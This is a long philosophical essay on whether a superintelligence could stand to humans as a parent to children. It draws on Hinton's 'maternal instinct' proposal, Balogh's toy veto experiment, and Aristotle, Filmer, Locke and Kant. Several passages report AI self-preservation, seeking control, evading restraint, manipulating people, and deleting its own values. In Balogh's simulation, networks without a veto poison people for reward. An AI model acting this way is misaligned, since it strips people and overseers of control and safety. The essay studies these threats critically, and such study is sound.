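# Permanent Childhood: Can a Superintelligence Stand to Humans as a Parent to Children?

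## The comparison with parenthood and the objection to it

A superintelligence, in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's standard sense, is an AI far more capable than any human at nearly every intellectual task. Most writing about superintelligence concerns the danger that it would harm people, but a smaller debate concerns what human life would be like under one that wished everybody well. Some people answer that humans would relate to it roughly as children relate to their parents. They offer this as a comfort, since nearly everyone starts life in the care of somebody who knows better, and few regard that as a misfortune. The main objection is that children grow up. Parents hold authority to prepare their children for a day when they no longer need it, so a superintelligence that never gave up its authority would keep humans in permanent childhood.

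### Guardians and wards

A mother forbids her six-year-old daughter to swim alone in the lake. Over the next few summers she teaches the girl to swim, watches from the bank, and eventually lets her swim alone. Another guardian sets the same rule and teaches his ward to swim, but he never lifts the rule. At thirty, she swims across the lake and back while he rows beside her, and he still forbids her to swim alone because he judges the water better than she does and always will. He isn't unkind, and on any particular day his rule may even be prudent.

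A guardian has authority to decide for another person, the ward. Minority is the ward's status. Release is the end of a guardian's authority, in one area of life or in all of them. The mother, for example, released her daughter from the swimming rule years before she stopped choosing the girl's school. Permanent minority is minority that never ends, as with the ward across the lake.

Parental authority is the standing permission of parents to decide for a child, and the duties that come with it. It covers diet, schooling, companions and medical care, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Parenthood and Procreation* (2012), and it includes a right to keep other people from deciding. A passer-by who thinks a girl is too young to swim in deep water may say so but may not set her rules. The permission shrinks as the child gets better at making decisions.

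Paternalism means interfering with or steering someone's choices for their own good and without their consent. Gerald Dworkin's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Paternalism*, gives the example of a government that bans swimming at a public beach when no lifeguard is there. The same rule is considered ordinary care when the swimmer is six but is controversial when she is thirty. John Stuart Mill, the Victorian philosopher, treated this as a difference in the burden of proof, which falls on whoever opposes interfering with a child but on whoever interferes with an adult of sound mind.

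Dworkin's short definition of paternalism requires interference against a person's will, which Schroeder (2020), in *Treating like a child*, considers too narrow. A parent who offers children dessert for finishing their vegetables is plainly steering them, even though the parent is not strictly interfering and the children welcome the offer. The wider sense matters for AI because a superintelligence that could arrange what people are offered might rarely need to forbid anything.

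### Minority in law

In law, childhood ends at a set age, called the age of majority. The United Nations' *Convention on the Rights of the Child* (1989), which every UN member state except the United States has ratified, defines a child as anyone under eighteen, unless national law sets an earlier age of majority.

Children gain a say well before that birthday. Under Article 5 of the Convention, states must respect the right of parents to direct and guide a child "in a manner consistent with the evolving capacities of the child". Under Article 12, adults must give a child's views due weight according to her age and maturity. "Evolving capacities" has since become the usual name for the idea that what adults may decide for a child should change as her abilities grow. In its *Statement of the Committee on the Rights of the Child* (2023), the UN committee that monitors the treaty says that parents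 should turn direction into reminders and advice, and later into "an exchange on an equal footing", with no fixed point for the change. The committee has also warned adults against using a child's immaturity as an excuse for authoritarian treatment.

UNICEF's *Growing with Rights* (2026) describes parents as deciding for a child until they think it right to hand the decision over, or until the child reaches a legal age. In a happy family the two roughly coincide, so the difference is easy to miss, but the guardian controls only the first. In most countries the man across the lake would have lost his power over his ward on her eighteenth birthday, whatever he thought of her swimming, unless a court had found her unable to decide for herself.

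The law can also give people freedom in stages. UNICEF gives the example of learner drivers. Some countries let teenagers drive before eighteen, on condition that they take lessons, drive under a qualified instructor, display a learner plate, and pass a practical test at the end.

### Which way the comparison runs

The worry about permanent childhood arises only when the comparison makes a superintelligence the parent and humans the children. Many people who hear AI compared with a family assume instead that humanity is the parent, which makes the comparison about how to bring up a machine. The roboticist Hans Moravec called future machines our "mind children", and Noema's *How Do You Plan To Raise Your Super-intelligent Child?* recommends looking at AI as people look at their own children.

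Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, has proposed something close to this, an AI that would care for people as a mother cares for her baby. A post on the forum LessWrong, *What are good analogies for the relationship humanity should have with a superintelligence?*, makes the proposal outright and grants that it will strike readers as "the wrong way around". Its author distrusts the more familiar version, in which AI is the child, because children succeed their parents and the comparison therefore implies that humanity is due for replacement. The author wants a superintelligence to treat human autonomy, meaning people's ability to run their own lives by their own judgement, as the goal of its care. The two sides disagree mostly about whether anything could hold it to that goal.

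### The objection step by step

1. The authority of parents over their children rests, at least partly, on its aim, which is that the children should become able to run their own lives.
2. The authority of a superintelligence over humans would have no such end: it would not be preparing them for a time when they ran their lives without it.
3. So the case for parental authority does not justify the authority of a superintelligence.

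The claim about parents has broad support. Brooks (2024), in *Republican Children*, argues that parental authority is legitimate when it aims at the child's future independence as an adult and interferes less as time passes. The governments that adopted the Convention wrote in its preamble that a child should be "fully prepared to live an individual life in society". Even philosophers who are sceptical of children's rights rely on the same idea. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Children's Rights*, Onora O'Neill responds to people who compare children with women and black people before their emancipation by arguing that childhood is a stage everyone goes through, whereas oppression keeps people in a permanent status. Her response fails if childhood never ends, because permanent wards look much more like the oppressed groups.

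The words "at least partly" are needed because a child's future independence is not the only possible justification for parental authority. The parents of a terminally ill child who will not live to eighteen still choose her doctors and her bedtime, and nobody thinks their authority lapsed with the diagnosis, though she will never become independent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses this case to show that such a child keeps her rights to welfare and protection. The case also shows that a child's present needs justify some of what parents do. Parents' own interests may justify some of it too. Harry Brighouse and Adam Swift, whose view appears in the encyclopedia's entry on parenthood, ground parents' rights in the goods that only raising a child can give, such as a child's spontaneous trust and affection.

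Neither point gives much support for a superintelligence ruling humans. Unlike the sick child, who cannot yet manage for herself, most adults can, at least by ordinary standards. Even if the machine had its own interest in looking after people, that would be an odd reason for it to rule them.

The claim about a superintelligence differs because it is partly a prediction. Daughters catch up with their mothers, and may be stronger swimmers by twenty, but humans might never catch up with a superintelligence. If it remained our guardian until we matched it, the guardianship might never end. The argument is probably weakest here, because the idea of a superintelligence doesn't settle what test it would use to decide when to stop, or whether its builders could fix a stopping point beforehand.

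What follows, if the steps hold, is fairly modest. The objection removes one justification and leaves others standing. Humans might consent to a superintelligence's authority, or grant it powers for the length of an emergency, and those powers would then owe nothing to parenthood. (John Locke, who denied in the seventeenth century that kings rule as fathers, did not conclude that all government was illegitimate.)

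A related objection concerns the power a superintelligence would have over us, largely regardless of how long it kept that power. Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, starts from the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky's 1970 remark that computers in control might keep us as pets if we were lucky. Sparrow argues that kindness would not make us free, because a kind owner can still do as he likes with his pet. In the "republican" theory of freedom, which the philosopher Philip Pettit revived from Roman sources, you are free only if nobody holds that sort of unchecked power over you. The objection would therefore apply to a superintelligence from its first day, even if it sincerely planned to step back.

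The charge of domination would seem to count against parents as well, and Brooks tries to solve that problem within the same theory. Brooks argues that parents do not dominate their children so long as their interference aims at the children's independence, diminishes over the years, and stays within limits that the community controls through discussion. If Brooks is right, a large part of what separates a parent from a master is that the parent eventually releases the child, and a guardian that never releases anyone cannot use the same defence.

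### Four replies

One reply is that competence alone justifies a parent's authority. The mother may overrule her daughter because she understands deep water and the girl does not, and the girl's later independence is welcome but not part of the justification. A superintelligence that understood medicine, money and war better than any human would then have as good a claim as any mother. Tamar Schapiro, whose work Schroeder discusses, pointed out that the skills children lack are likely to be ones that many competent adults lack too, so an argument from skill could justify putting adults under guardians as well. Someone who defends a superintelligence this way has to accept guardianship for all humans. Competence alone also does not explain why the passer-by at the lake, who may be a trained lifeguard, has no say over the girl's bedtime.

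Others might accept that humans would remain children and ask why that would be bad. Gheaus's *Childhood* contrasts the traditional view of children as unfinished adults with a view that has recently gained ground among philosophers, on which children have valuable capacities of their own and privileged access to some sources of value. If the newer view is right, a very long childhood has some advantages. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on children's rights offers an answer, using Peter Pan to distinguish being a child forever in a child's world from remaining a child in our adult world. It isn't clear how well this answer applies if no human grows up, because there may then be no adult world, or only the machine's.

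Child liberationists deny that parents are entitled to rule their children. In the 1970s, John Holt and Richard Farson argued that children should have all the rights that adults have. If they were right, the objection can no longer contrast the legitimate, temporary authority of parents with the permanent authority of a superintelligence. But the comparison with parenthood can't justify a superintelligence's rule either, because parents never had the authority it appeals to. A stronger liberationist argument is that children are incapable of deciding partly because adults don't let them decide, and adults then cite the incapacity as the reason for not letting them. A superintelligence that decided everything for humans could make them incapable in the same way, and their incapacity would then seem to justify its rule.

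The remaining reply accepts that guardianship needs to end and proposes to design it that way. The LessWrong post describes such an arrangement, in which the parent slowly removes supports as the child becomes more competent. Rules for learner drivers show that lawmakers already know how to write a permission that widens by stages. It is harder to find an independent examiner, as a learner driver has when someone other than her parents decides whether she has passed. If a superintelligence judged that humanity was not ready, it is hard to think of anyone with both the standing to review that judgment and the power to enforce a different one.

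Narrower disputes underlie these replies. People disagree about how good the case for a caring superintelligence is, and whether comparing rulers with fathers ever supported anything. They also disagree about what permits adults to overrule children, when that permission lapses, whether age can mark that moment, and whether a ward must only manage well enough or must match the guardian. Philosophers have argued that a child has a right to an open future, and humanity might have one too. Never growing up may or may not be bad in itself, and overprotection, by parents or by AI, may weaken the people it is supposed to help. Parents age and die, which a machine need not do. Past guardians have promised their wards independence, and their conduct is some evidence of whether such promises are kept. A final engineering and legal problem is whether anyone could write an end to guardianship that a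 superintelligence would have to honour.

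## The case for a superintelligence that cares like a parent

The best-known case for a parental superintelligence comes from Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in physics. In August 2025 he told Ai4, an industry conference in Las Vegas, that technology companies were wrong to try to keep humans "dominant" over "submissive" machines. As Egan reported in *The ‘godfather of AI’ reveals the only way humanity can survive*, Hinton wanted developers to build "maternal instincts" into AI instead, so that it would still care about people once it was much smarter than they are.

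Hinton argues that whatever goal people give a smart AI, it will soon also try to stay alive and get more control, since both help with nearly everything else. He expects people who try to restrain it to fail, because it will find ways around them. He thinks it could manage people as easily as an adult bribes a three-year-old with candy. If nobody can stop it, everybody's safety depends on its wanting the right things. Hinton knows of only one case in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one, a baby with its mother. He said that if AI doesn't parent people, it will replace them.

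There is more than one case of the less intelligent controlling the more intelligent. Company boards direct scientists who are cleverer than they are, and voters dismiss governments full of experts. But the gap in intelligence there is small, and laws that bind both sides keep the arrangement in place. Hinton told GZERO Media (2025) that smarter things tend to be in charge of dumber ones. Apart perhaps from people and their cats, it is hard to think of another exception where the gap is as wide as between a mother and a newborn.

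### What the baby controls

When a baby cries at night, its mother gets up, but she decides whether the crying means hunger or a fever, what the baby eats, and which doctor sees it. When the baby crawls towards the stairs, she carries it back however loudly it protests. Hinton's phrase about a mother "controlled by her baby" describes the baby's influence over her but leaves out her power over the baby.

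Some of Hinton's later remarks make the AI's power over humans plainer. He has said that people need AI mothers rather than AI assistants, because you can fire an assistant but "you can't fire your mother" (Boran, 2026, *AI’s ‘maternal instinct’ reveals a narrow view of gender roles*). *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies aren’t concerned with the AI endgame* (Rogelberg, 2026) quotes him as saying, "They will be the mothers, and we will be the babies." Speaking about superintelligence more generally in September 2026, he warned that even a very benevolent one would often take control away from people, simply to get things done (Ma, 2026, *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*). Hinton thinks humans will lose control anyway, and he wants them to have influence over something devoted to them when they do.

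It may be worth giving up power to a superintelligence that cares for humans like a parent. Babies have almost no power, and most of them do well. If Hinton is right that control will fail, the alternative is an equally powerful machine that doesn't care what happens to anyone.

But his model is of a mother with an infant, and it doesn't cover the child growing up. Hinton told the conference that most AI mothers would keep their instinct because "they don't want us to die", which is a good enough aim for the first year of life. The man who rows beside his thirty-year-old ward doesn't want her to die either, and his rule against swimming alone serves that aim well. A superintelligence could do everything Hinton asks and still treat people as that man treats her. Hinton was talking about how to avoid extinction, though, and a proposal that achieved that would be worth a great deal even if it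 didn't settle how much freedom people would have.

### Whether the care would last

A superintelligence could presumably rewrite its own code and so delete its maternal instinct. According to Zhao (2025), Hinton replies that it wouldn't want to. Most human mothers would refuse to switch off their instinct even if life became easier, because they know the child would suffer. More generally, anyone who considers changing what they care about has to judge the change by what they care about now, and by that standard ceasing to care usually looks terrible.

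This covers only changes the machine chooses. Care might also fade as the machine keeps learning, or be lost when it builds a successor, without any decision to drop it. Hinton seems to have become less sure. EconoTimes' *2024 Nobel Laureate Geoffrey Hinton Says Future AI Must Protect People* (2026), drawing on the news agency EFE, reports that he questioned whether the protective drive could last in systems that can change their own code, speaking at a science festival in Tenerife in October 2026.

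Hinton also doesn't know how to build such a superintelligence. When someone asked him in November 2025 whether work on the proposal had begun, he answered "Not really", according to Balogh's *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026). Balogh has since made a small formal attempt. He argues that a machine has to be a child before it can be a mother, so the first job is to raise it.

Balogh does this in a tiny simulated world where a few people get thirsty and ask for water, which is sometimes poisoned. A "child" network can bring the water, replace it, or continue a task of its own that earns it a reward. During the upbringing, a "mother" network stops harmful actions and trains the child to score each action by how acceptable it is for the person it affects. After the mother leaves, a veto restricts the child to actions with acceptable scores, or to the least bad ones if none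 is acceptable, even if another action would earn more reward.

In one trial, networks with the veto poisoned nobody in five runs, even after Balogh raised the reward for their own task thirtyfold. Without the veto, networks in three of the five runs were still poisoning people before the increase, although they had learned to score the harmful actions correctly. The trial as a whole failed the criteria Balogh had set in advance, two of which Balogh now considers badly posed. In one run, the network kept causing avoidable harm. In another experiment, networks trained to take account of later consequences caused no avoidable harm in 486 episodes.

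These results support Hinton's view that care and capability can vary independently, since the child's own task can become far more rewarding without weakening its care. But they don't support his view that a machine would choose to keep its care. Balogh's guarantees assume that nothing tampers with the veto, and Balogh has no general result showing that the child would want to keep the veto.

The scoring also defines what "care" means in the simulation. An action gets full marks if it relieves someone's thirst or does no harm, a low mark if it leaves a request unanswered past its deadline, and zero if it poisons somebody. Nobody in the simulation learns to fetch their own water, and the network would earn no marks for teaching them. A toy model has to leave things out, but this one, like Hinton's comparison, leaves out a parent's work of teaching children to look after themselves.

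Other critics doubt that a machine could have a maternal instinct. The philosopher Paul Thagard, whose objection Boran endorses, points out that the human instinct depends on chemistry, physiology and neural mechanisms that computers lack. Hinton could fairly reply that he needs only something that does the same job, but this reply weakens his evidence. If mothers are reliable because of hormones and a long evolutionary history, their reliability is little evidence about a machine that has neither.

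Boran also calls the comparison sexist, though not necessarily in intent, because it treats care as feminine and self-sacrifice as natural for women. Hinton could answer most of this objection by saying "parent" instead of "mother", which would change his argument little. Boran also doubts that mothers have such an instinct. That objection is harder to answer, but it may not weaken Hinton's argument. If human parents mostly learn to care, engineers have no ready-made instinct to copy, but it is also easier to believe that a machine could learn to care.

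### Care that aims at independence

The LessWrong proposal goes further than Hinton's by making human autonomy the goal of the parent's care. Its author, who offers it tentatively, expects people to hand some power to AI agents that make better decisions than they do. But people would keep the crucial decisions, and their say would grow as civilisation matured. The parent would gradually remove supports and let its children make small mistakes in a setting where no mistake was catastrophic. It would also tolerate choices that looked silly and values unlike its own.

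By this standard, the man on the lake is a bad parent. That gives the proposal a clear advantage over Hinton's, because a superintelligence of this kind would prepare humans for independence, which the objection from permanent childhood assumes it would not do. Its weak point is its treatment of small mistakes, because a toddler who falls over hurts only himself, whereas a civilisation that mishandles a virus may not get another try. If the guardian must always prevent catastrophes, and new technology keeps making new ones possible, its authority might shrink in most areas of life but never end where the stakes are highest. Any plan for staged release would have to deal with this.

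*The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem* (2026) recommends that humans gradually loosen their control as AI develops, as parents do with a growing child. It cites Glenn, head of the Millennium Project, who compares today's narrow systems to small children, human-level AI to a teenager and superintelligence to an adult. This plan ends with a superintelligence free of human control and leaves open what it would then owe the people who raised it.

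Research on caregiving gives the developmental version some support. Moral and political theories often describe people who trade benefits, and Gopnik (2023), in *Caregiving in Philosophy, Biology & Political Economy*, argues that care fits such theories badly. An infant can't return the benefits it receives. As the Templeton World Charity Foundation summarises Gopnik's view, a caregiver with more resources helps someone with fewer reach that person's own goals. On this account, according to Rousse (2026) in *Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI*, a good caregiver has no fixed result in mind and tries to support the other person's developing ability to act for themselves. If Gopnik is right, a large gap in power doesn't by itself mean that the stronger party's goals prevail.

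Caring for someone doesn't always lead to their independence. Gopnik's examples of care include frail old people as well as infants, and nobody looks after a man with dementia to make him independent. Good care helps him live as he wishes for as long as possible, though his carers' authority over him will probably grow. A superintelligence could meet Gopnik's description of a good caregiver and still see humanity as being in that man's position. Gopnik also holds that care usually develops in close personal relationships, and that markets and states both struggle to provide it. A single system responsible for eight billion people would be more like a state than a mother in that respect.

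Christian (2025), in *Computational Frameworks for Human Care*, follows the same idea through the history of AI alignment, the effort to make AI do what people want. Programmers first wrote the behaviour by hand and later designed rewards for it. Then they had machines learn from demonstrations, and later from people's preferences among several results. In Rousse's summary, Christian thinks these changes bring AI closer to caregiving in two ways. Training a system comes to resemble raising a child who can act on its own, and the system may later look after people once it is more capable than they are.

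Christian worries that a superintelligence would spoil people. A machine that learns only from what people choose at the moment is like a parent who serves dessert whenever the children ask. Real carers often go against what someone wants now for that person's wider good. But that is paternalism, and Schroeder and others disagree about why parents may practise it on children.

Rousse's discussion suggests a limit on such care, drawn from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's distinction between what people want and what they want to want. A smoker may want a cigarette and also wish that he didn't. If he has asked his wife to hide the packet, she is holding him to his own standard when she refuses to hand it over, but if he is content to smoke, she is imposing hers. A caring superintelligence would be easier to accept if it refused people only what they had asked it to withhold, though it might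 also be very good at persuading them that they had asked.

Rousse gives such a superintelligence a reason to hold back. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has warned of "human enfeeblement", in which people leave so much to machines that they lose the knowledge needed to run their own civilisation. Rousse thinks people could lose something more basic, the capacity to care about anything. Caring, on this view, is a set of skills that people keep only by using them. The skills are noticing that something matters, putting it into words, committing oneself without a guarantee of success, and making promises to one another so that things get done. Rousse's example is the phrase "sexual harassment", which helped women see more clearly what was happening to them at work and organise against it. An AI that writes people's arguments and picks their best option takes away their chances to practise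 these skills.

The argument is conceptual, and Rousse offers no measurements of anyone losing these skills. If it is right, a guardian that did everything for its wards would be failing them by its own standards. It also could not take their contentment as proof that all was well, because people who had stopped caring would not complain. But a guardian can hold back without releasing its wards, by leaving nearly every decision to them while keeping the right to step in.

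### Keeping humans in charge

Fei-Fei Li, an AI researcher and longtime friend of Hinton's, disagreed with him at the same conference. Egan reports that Li called for AI that preserves human dignity and agency, and said that nobody should have to give up their dignity because a tool is powerful. They may disagree because Li thinks of AI as a tool, while Hinton expects a machine that no longer works like one. Emmett Shear, who briefly ran OpenAI and now heads the alignment company Softmax, suggested that humans and AI form collaborative relationships. That would keep humans from being in the position of children, but partners usually need each other, and it isn't obvious what a superintelligence would need from people.

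Boran wants governance and accountability, and regards talk of mothers as a substitute for a missing engineering answer. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, similarly called in November 2026 for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. If humans could keep control, the question of permanent childhood would never come up. Hinton's speech in Las Vegas implies that they can't, whatever governments agree. Yet in October 2026 he joined 400 scientists in calling for a global body to contain AI, as Constantin (2026) reports in *‘We’re creating alien beings’*. He may see containment as a way to gain time while somebody works out how to make AI care about people.

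Sparrow would reject Hinton's bargain even if the care never failed, because a kind master is still a master. On this view, people under another's power are free only if they can effectively contest how that power is used, and a baby can't. Sparrow advises reconsidering whether to pursue AI research at all.

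## Fathers as a model for rulers

Kings once claimed a father's authority over their adult subjects, and in seventeenth-century England this was a serious theory of government. The philosophers who attacked it and later versions of it developed many of the arguments that people now use against a permanent guardian. But they were writing about human rulers, who are rarely much wiser than their subjects, and any argument that depends on this may not apply to a superintelligence.

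### Aristotle's kinds of rule

Some Greeks thought that ruling was a single skill, which a master used on a few people, the head of a household on more, and a king on a whole country. In *Politics*, written in the fourth century BC, Aristotle replied that there are different kinds of rule. A master rules slaves. Citizens of a constitutional state are equals, so they take turns governing. A father rules his children as a king rules his subjects. The father loves his children, and they respect him for his age.

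For Aristotle, the kind of rule that suits a person depends largely on their ability to deliberate, or think through what to do. He held that a natural slave lacks this ability, a woman has it "without authority", and a child has it in an immature form. He gave little evidence for the first two claims, and few readers now accept them. But the difference between lacking an ability and not yet having developed it is still useful. A child will outgrow a father's rule, while someone who could never deliberate would need a master for life. Aristotle thought such a person would be better off with a master, as tame animals are better off under human rule.

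Humans could still deliberate after a superintelligence arrived, so on this test they would remain free adults. However, in a later book of the *Politics*, Aristotle also considered the size of the gap between ruler and ruled. He thought that if some men surpassed the rest as far as gods and heroes supposedly do, and everybody could see it, it would clearly be better for them to rule permanently. He dropped the idea because no real king has that kind of superiority. A superintelligence might have it, which makes this passage unusually helpful to anybody defending its rule.

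Some of Aristotle's other remarks are less helpful to the comparison. He said that a king should be of the same kind as his subjects, as a father is with his son. He didn't explain why, and his own example of a fatherly king was Homer's Zeus, a god who rules mortals. He also observed that young people don't resent being governed, especially if they will have the same privilege when they reach the right age. Permanent wards would never have that privilege, so they would lack this reason to accept being governed.

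### Filmer's inherited fatherhood

Sir Robert Filmer, an English royalist, wrote *Patriarcha, or the Natural Power of Kings* around 1640, and it was published in 1680, after his death. His opponents held that people are born free and gave kings their power, and some of them concluded that the people could take it back. Filmer thought other royalists had been wrong to grant that people are born free, a premise on which that conclusion depends.

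Filmer's argument starts with Adam, whom God created before anyone else and made lord of the world. Cardinal Bellarmine, the Jesuit whom Filmer was answering, had written that if God had made many men out of the earth, each would have been prince over his own descendants. Filmer took this as an admission that fatherhood makes a man a king. Since God made only Adam this way, everyone after him was born under his authority. Adam's sons had power over their own children, but Adam, as the grandfather, remained above them all. Filmer also held that a father's power was as great as any king's, citing Genesis, where Judah sentences his daughter-in-law Thamar to death, and Abraham leads 318 soldiers of his own household and makes a treaty with a neighbouring ruler.

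Filmer held that when a father died, his heir took over this power, even over the heir's own brothers. Noah divided the world among three sons, and the nations that scattered from Babel were families ruled by fathers. Filmer knew that the king of England had not fathered the English, but he argued that kings are the heirs of those first fathers, or that subjects must regard them as such, and that they inherit the right without being their subjects' literal fathers. A boy who inherits the throne becomes father to a "greyheaded multitude". If people no longer know who the rightful heir is, Filmer blames their ignorance, and power returns to the heads of families, who may give it to someone else.

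Filmer's subjects never come of age. In *The Anarchy of a Limited or Mixed Monarchy* (1648), he remarked that "in nature there is no nonage" (minority), meaning that if people aren't free at birth, nature sets no later age at which they become free. He concluded in *Directions for Obedience*, a companion piece to *Observations upon Aristotle's Politiques* (1652), that everybody is born subject to the man who begot him. Growing up doesn't release him; he stays subject for life unless God intervenes, his father grants him paternal power, or his father dies. Roman fathers had a similar power over grown sons.

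Filmer thought there were limits on what fathers could do. He summed up a king's duties as fatherly care, which meant preserving, feeding, clothing, instructing and defending his people, and said that the law of nature bound the king to provide it. But no subject could enforce this duty, just as no child anywhere could sue a father for governing unjustly.

The man who rows beside his thirty-year-old ward could have cited all this to justify his authority, but it would help a superintelligence much less. Filmer's king rules by descent from Adam, not because he knows better, so even a boy can be king. A machine has no such descent. If begetting a child gives a father power over it, the engineers who built the machine ought to rule it. Filmer could at most have treated a superintelligence as a usurper. He did advise people to obey usurpers as far as their own preservation required, and said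 that anyone who displaces the rightful ruler takes on that ruler's duty to protect the people.

### Locke's reply

John Locke begins the chapter on parents in his *Second Treatise of Government* (1689) by arguing that a mother has as much right to her children's obedience as a father. Filmer kept quoting the commandment as "Honour thy father", leaving out the mother, whom it mentions next. If kingship grew out of parenthood, the first parents would have ruled jointly, which undermines the case for rule by one person. Filmer had already argued in 1648 that God put Eve under Adam, so this part of the dispute depends on how one reads Genesis.

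Locke disagrees with Filmer more deeply about where a father's power comes from. Filmer gave fathers power first and attached duties to it, whereas Locke derived the power from the duty. Children are born helpless, God requires parents to keep them alive and educate them, and parents may give orders because they could not do this otherwise. So a father who abandons his child loses his power, and a man who takes in a foundling gains it. The power doesn't extend to the child's life or property, and it ends when the job is done, like swaddling clothes that loosen and eventually drop off. Hall (2011), in *Origins and Departures*, notes that many contemporary philosophers follow Locke in treating parental authority as fiduciary, meaning that parents hold it in trust for the child.

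A parent's job is done when the child can understand the law and keep within it, which English law presumed at twenty-one and sometimes sooner. Locke chose this test because he thought freedom depends on law. People are free when they can live as they please within laws that protect them from everyone else's whims, and someone who can't understand those laws can't yet live that way. Once a son reaches "the estate that made his father a freeman", he is free too, even if his father remains the cleverer man all his life. Locke accepted that unusual ability can raise some people above the rest, but denied that it gives them any right to rule.

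Grown children still owe their parents honour, gratitude and support for life, though how much they owe depends on the trouble the parents took. Locke suspected that many people had mistaken this debt for a duty to obey. A king owes his mother honour, but she doesn't govern him. If a superintelligence cured people's diseases and ended their wars, they might owe it a great deal without owing it obedience.

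Locke also used the boy king to argue that a person can be under authority as a child and have a right to freedom all along. If Adam's true heir died just after his son was born, the baby would be monarch of the world. His mother, nurse and tutors would still tell him what to do until he could reason, and nobody would say that he had lost his kingdom. Locke wrote that if anybody asked when Locke's own son would be old enough to be free, he would answer that it was when the king was old enough to govern.

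Locke agreed with Filmer and Aristotle that the first kings were probably fathers, but explained it differently. In a remote household, the grown children kept taking their quarrels to the man who had always settled them. They trusted him and did not want to leave his care, so he gradually became their king without anyone noticing. Locke argued that the children's consent made the father's rule legitimate, though he admitted that this consent was tacit and "scarce avoidable". He added that later rulers abused this loose authority, and the people then needed laws to limit it.

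People might well come under a superintelligence's rule in the same way, by asking it to settle small matters and finding it fair. Locke's account would apparently count that as consent, which is a weakness if nobody could easily have refused. His remedy for abuse also assumes subjects strong enough to impose laws on their ruler.

### People who never reach reason

Locke made an exception for people who, because of "defects that may happen out of the ordinary course of nature", never become able to know the law and live by it. He called them "lunatics and ideots" and said that they stay under the government of others for as long as the incapacity lasts. A defender of permanent guardianship could try to use this exception by arguing that every human is in the same position compared with a superintelligence.

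The argument fails by Locke's own standard. Ordinary adults can understand the law today, and the arrival of a cleverer being wouldn't change that. The exception also concerns individuals who fall short of what is usual for humans, which the species as a whole can't do.

This answer is less secure if the law itself changes. A superintelligence might manage pandemics or money by rules too intricate for any human to understand, and adults would then be incapable of knowing the law. But Locke held that a law binds only people who can learn of it, and that they learn of it through reason. Rules beyond human understanding would therefore not be law for humans, and failing to understand them couldn't turn adults into minors. Locke would probably still have accepted some restrictions. He wrote that a law that only keeps people out of "bogs and precipices" hardly deserves to be called confinement.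 A superintelligence that only prevented extinction might fit that description, provided that people could see the danger for themselves.

The enfeeblement Russell warns of could also bring people under the exception, if it left them unable to live by law without help. But Locke's guardian has a duty to educate, and a guardian that let its wards decline that far would have broken the duty that gave it power.

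Locke's premise about equality leaves a more serious gap. He argued that people are naturally equal because they are creatures "of the same species and rank" with the same faculties. A superintelligence would not be of our species and might not be of our rank, so this argument doesn't exclude its rule, but it doesn't give it a right to rule either. Locke's God has authority over adults because he made them, and Locke told parents that their children were God's workmanship, not their own. A superintelligence would have even less of a maker's claim than parents do, since it made nobody. Locke also based adult freedom directly on having reason, which people would still have however intelligent other beings became.

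Even a person who fell under the exception would have a guardian, not a king. Locke said that looking after people who lack reason is part of the ordinary duty to care for offspring until they can manage, and is hardly evidence of royal power. Still, anyone who ties freedom to reason has to exclude some human beings, and that gives great power to whoever judges who is reasonable. Quoting the theologian Richard Hooker, Locke thought that common sense could recognise a reasonable adult more easily than learning could define one. That is less reassuring when the judge is a machine rather than a neighbour.

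### Kant on government by kindness

Locke wanted parents to stop giving orders at the right time, but Immanuel Kant thought parental care was never the right basis for governing adults. In *Theory and Practice* (1793), Kant imagined a government that treats its people as a kind father treats his children. It decides how they should be happy, and they depend on its goodwill to want them happy at all. He called this the "greatest conceivable despotism". He argued that people disagree about what happiness is, so it can't be the basis of a law that applies to everyone. He thought law should protect each person's freedom as far as it is compatible with everyone else's, and let people seek happiness in their own way. He wanted a "patriotic" government instead, in which everyone, including the head of state, regards the country as the parent they came from and as something they must pass on.

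None of this depends on rulers being stupid or selfish. Kant also thought that equality before the law is compatible with the greatest inequality in mental ability, so intellect alone would give a superintelligence no privileges. But his complaint was about the purpose of laws, and he had little objection to a strong ruler. He placed the head of state beyond all coercion and said that subjects who expected a law to make them unhappy could only obey it. He also denied the vote to women, servants and labourers. Kant might not have considered an all-powerful machine a paternal government if it enforced laws people could have agreed to and never tried to make anyone happy, though Sparrow would still call it a master.

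Nine years earlier, in *An Answer to the Question: "What is Enlightenment?"* (1784), Kant had put much of the blame on the wards. He defined immaturity, for which he used the German legal term for minority, as the inability to use one's own understanding without someone else's guidance. He thought people bring it on themselves when they have enough understanding but lack the courage to use it. A man who relies on a book for his understanding, a pastor for his conscience and a doctor for his diet need not make any effort. His guardians then warn him how dangerous it would be to walk alone. Kant thought the man would learn to walk after a few falls, but conceded that people whose guardians have never let them use their own understanding can't do so at first.

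This is a fairly close description of relying on a superintelligence, although following a better doctor isn't cowardly. Kant's modest remedy was to let people criticise everything in print, including the laws they were obeying, which he expected to make them gradually more able to act freely. Frederick the Great of Prussia allowed such argument about religion and kept a large army. Kant praised him as the man who first released mankind from immaturity, as far as government could. A superintelligence could imitate Frederick by allowing criticism, but he did so without ever offering to give up the throne.

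Kant also limited what people can consent to. He considered a church council that binds itself by oath to fixed doctrines to keep a permanent guardianship over its members and the people. He wrote that such a contract is void, even if the highest authorities ratify it, because one generation may not stop the next from correcting its mistakes. A people could accept such restrictions for a short, fixed period while it looked for something better. By the same reasoning, humanity could appoint a superintelligence as guardian for an emergency but could not make the appointment permanent, even by vote.

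### Tocqueville's test

The French aristocrat Alexis de Tocqueville expected permanent guardianship to come from elected governments. In the second volume of *Democracy in America* (1840), he described an "immense and tutelary power" over a nation of equal and isolated people. This power is mild and thorough, keeping people safe, supplying their needs, managing their main concerns and helping them enjoy themselves. He wrote that it would be like a parent's authority if it aimed to prepare people for adulthood, but it tries to keep them in "perpetual childhood".

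He thought no Roman emperor could have ruled this way, because none had the information or administration to direct every subject personally. A superintelligence would have both.

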